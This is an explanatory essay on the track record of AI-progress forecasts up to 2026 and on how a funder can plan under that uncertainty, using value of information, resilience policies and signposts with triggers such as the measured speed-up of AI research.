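Todd sits on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, and has compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened by October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
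| METR's 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Probably September 2026, though checking could take years |
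| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters) | None so far |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders usually expected it a little too soon. Todd suggests that if these leaders said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen months.

The table contains fewer independent mistakes than it seems to, because misjudging the pace of progress would have caused errors in several rows. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that fast trend and the slower one before it, but the fast trend continued.

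Some forecasts have predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and in July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%. The first figure is an average over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions would already have given 75%.

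AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks high-profile public predictions. By September, five had reached their deadlines and four of those had failed. The correct one was that AI would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the failed predictions were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and high-profile ones are probably less accurate than average. Still, they fit Todd's results, in which AI passed tests much earlier than forecasters expected but had not yet had a large effect on the economy.

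There is much less evidence about how well people can forecast AI's effects on society. Most forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment so far, but someone who always predicts no large change will look good until one comes. Nuño Sempere of the forecasting group Samotsvety makes this point in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* with the example of a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance that it doesn't happen in ten years is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If it doesn't, someone who said 0% every year will have a better record than someone who correctly said 2%.

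Forecasts also tend to be less accurate the further ahead they reach. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' accuracy on world politics fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. In a later study, experts did fairly well over 25 years, but the questions were about things that change slowly. The foundation needs a ten-year forecast about something that AI may change quickly. If such a forecast would be right 60% of the time, it is worth at most 4% of the foundation's budget.

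### Whether to pay for more forecasting

People who favour forecasting research mainly want to learn which basic picture of the future is right, rather than get a more exact date for AI's arrival. For example, they want to know whether AI systems that learn from text and video can soon do physical work too. If they can't, the world might have brilliant AI mathematicians for many years before it has a robot that can take blood in a village clinic. Researchers can begin to answer this question now by training systems on one kind of data and measuring how much that training helps them with another kind. The answer would help the foundation judge whether to expect a gradual or an abrupt transformation.

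Critics reply that forecasting takes capable people away from solving problems. Even perfect forecasts would not by themselves make AI safer. Researchers probably learn more in their first few weeks on a forecasting question than in the next few years, whereas work on a solution may stay productive for longer. Once a funder has committed to AI safety, its choice of projects may depend more on whether a method is technically plausible than on when transformative AI will arrive.

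The last point applies the concept of value of information. A forecast is worth little to a funder whose choice is already fixed, but it could be worth a great deal to one still choosing between fields. So the critics are probably right about many AI safety researchers but wrong about the tropical-disease foundation.

Sempere is sympathetic to forecasting but thinks its results seldom affect anyone's decisions. One tournament on AI progress included questions about how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and how much software would contribute to America's GDP. Few people make decisions that depend on either number. He suggests asking instead whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or how a funder will later judge its own grants. Forecasters also tend to spend little time on each question, because forecasting websites pay them little or nothing.

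Other difficulties are harder to fix. Vague terms such as "human-level" take a lot of work to define well. The outcomes people care about most, such as whether AI kills a large share of humanity, become known too late for anyone to learn from them. If a forecast of great danger leads people to act, they may avert the danger and make the forecast look wrong. Sempere also suspects that in AI the truth often isn't among the possibilities forecasters consider, since almost nobody foresaw large language models. But he warns against switching to scenario planning for that reason. Scenario planners may assume even more firmly that they know roughly what the future will look like, and may have no way of noticing that all their scenarios are bad. The foundation's three scenarios are open to this criticism.

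Forecasts are becoming cheaper. A team of superforecasters used to charge thousands of dollars and take weeks. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. At these lower prices, even a forecast worth 0.2 units may be a good purchase.

However, funders mostly need conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one thing is if another happens. In a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts expect gradual improvement but still rate AI below the top superforecasters. A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose ministries that publish good drug data use new research 60% of the time and others use it 20%. The foundation can't conclude that paying a ministry to publish data would triple its use of research, because well-run ministries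 may tend to do both.

### Work that pays off whatever the forecast

A funder can also choose work that doesn't need a good forecast. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. Resilience measures include early-warning systems and help for the people who defend computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach to restricting powerful AI to a few groups, because everyone would then depend on those few not to fail. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, but they want policies that people with other expectations could accept.

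They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, for instance by funding research on risks and collecting reports on how people use AI and how it fails. Such evidence is closer to what the foundation needs than benchmark scores are. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's November tests of judgement but said much more work was needed.

*Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the American think tank Institute for Progress, similarly recommends adapting to uncertainty while working to reduce it. Some of the uncertainty will remain however much anyone spends. No forecaster could have been expected to foresee that video game hardware would lead to the chips that train today's AI, or that Google's efforts to improve its search engine would lead to the design of today's language models. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann correctly predicted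 the automation that semiconductors would bring and the danger of climate change, but he also expected cheap nuclear energy everywhere. The institute thinks better measurement could reduce much of the uncertainty about AI's capabilities and effects.

Its most useful example is software for power grids and other critical systems. Engineers could prove mathematically that this software is secure, but the work would be extremely expensive today, and AI might suddenly make it cheap. The institute would therefore wait and measure AI's ability to do the work. Meanwhile, it would streamline government purchasing rules so that agencies can act when the price falls. The foundation could do the same by getting ethical approval and the ministry's consent for a new type of trial before it knows whether it will need one.

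Resilience may fail if change is abrupt, because people need time to notice harm and respond. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. Mother Jones calls that timeline an outlier even among people who worry about AI, most of whom think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. But governments may also need years to respond. *Radical Optionality* describes the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than laws can adapt.

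A small chance of abrupt change can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose gradual change has a 90% chance and would do 1 unit of harm, while abrupt change has a 10% chance and would do 50. Expected harm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 units. If resilience prevents 80% of the harm from gradual change but only 10% of the harm from abrupt change, expected harm falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 45 = 4.68 units, a reduction of about 21%. A programme that works well in nine futures out of ten therefore leaves most of the expected harm in place. Preparations that work without a quick response, such as stocks of medicine and paper copies of health records, would do better, but they can't stop every kind of disaster.

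### Signposts

A funder that can't forecast well can decide in advance what would change its mind. It can borrow signposts and triggers from adaptive pathways, a planning method used by water planners. For AI, a good signpost is much more likely to appear in some scenarios than in others.

Suppose the foundation starts the field study and agrees to review it after three years. Its signpost is the share of the ministry's clinics where AI chooses treatments without a nurse or doctor checking each case, and its trigger is 20%. The foundation thinks the chance of reaching the trigger within three years is 5% under little change, 40% under gradual transformation and 50% under abrupt transformation, which might not have begun by the review.

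If clinics reach the trigger, the chance of little change falls from 33% to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.50), or about 5%. Continuing the field study is worth 2.3 units in that case. Policy research would be worth 5.4 with a full budget, or 3.8 if the foundation has already spent 30% of its money, so the foundation should switch to policy research. If clinics don't reach the trigger, the chance of little change rises to 46% and the field study continues. Adding a review raises the plan's expected value from 5.33 to 5.80. This gain of 0.47 is much less than 2.33 because the trigger is an unreliable sign and comes after the foundation has spent some of the money.

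METR's time horizon would be a poor signpost for this decision. Suppose the foundation thinks the horizon has a 90% chance of doubling next year under little change, 95% under gradual transformation and 98% under abrupt transformation. The field study would then be the best choice whether or not the horizon doubles. If it doubles, the chance of little change falls only to about 32%, and if it doesn't, the case for the field study gets stronger.

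The speed of AI research is a better signpost for a funder of AI safety. Suppose the funder pays for a four-year training programme and would move half the money to urgent work if AI at least doubled the speed of progress at the leading companies. METR's November estimate of this speed-up at Anthropic was close to 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. If the funder had defined its trigger only as "twice as fast", its board could now argue about whether it had been reached.

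The funder can avoid the argument by working out how sure it needs to be. Suppose moving the money costs 2 units if the speed-up turns out to be smaller, and failing to move it costs 8 units if the speed-up is real. Moving is the better choice when

8 × chance that the speed-up is real > 2 × chance that it isn't

which means a chance above 20%. An estimate close to 2 implies a chance of somewhat under a half, so the funder should move the money. If it had instead waited for the bottom of METR's range to pass 2, it would have been demanding near certainty before acting on a danger that justifies acting at 20%.

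Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra interprets METR's report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A funder that had scheduled its first review for the year when experts expected the threshold to matter would have missed the crossing.

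Outsiders also need someone to keep publishing the measurement. METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, and Anthropic decides what the public can read. OpenAI thinks governments should require AI companies to report such indicators. Until governments do, a funder needs a second indicator, such as OpenAI's success rates on research tasks. The funder should also set a date for reviewing its plan even if no new figures appear.
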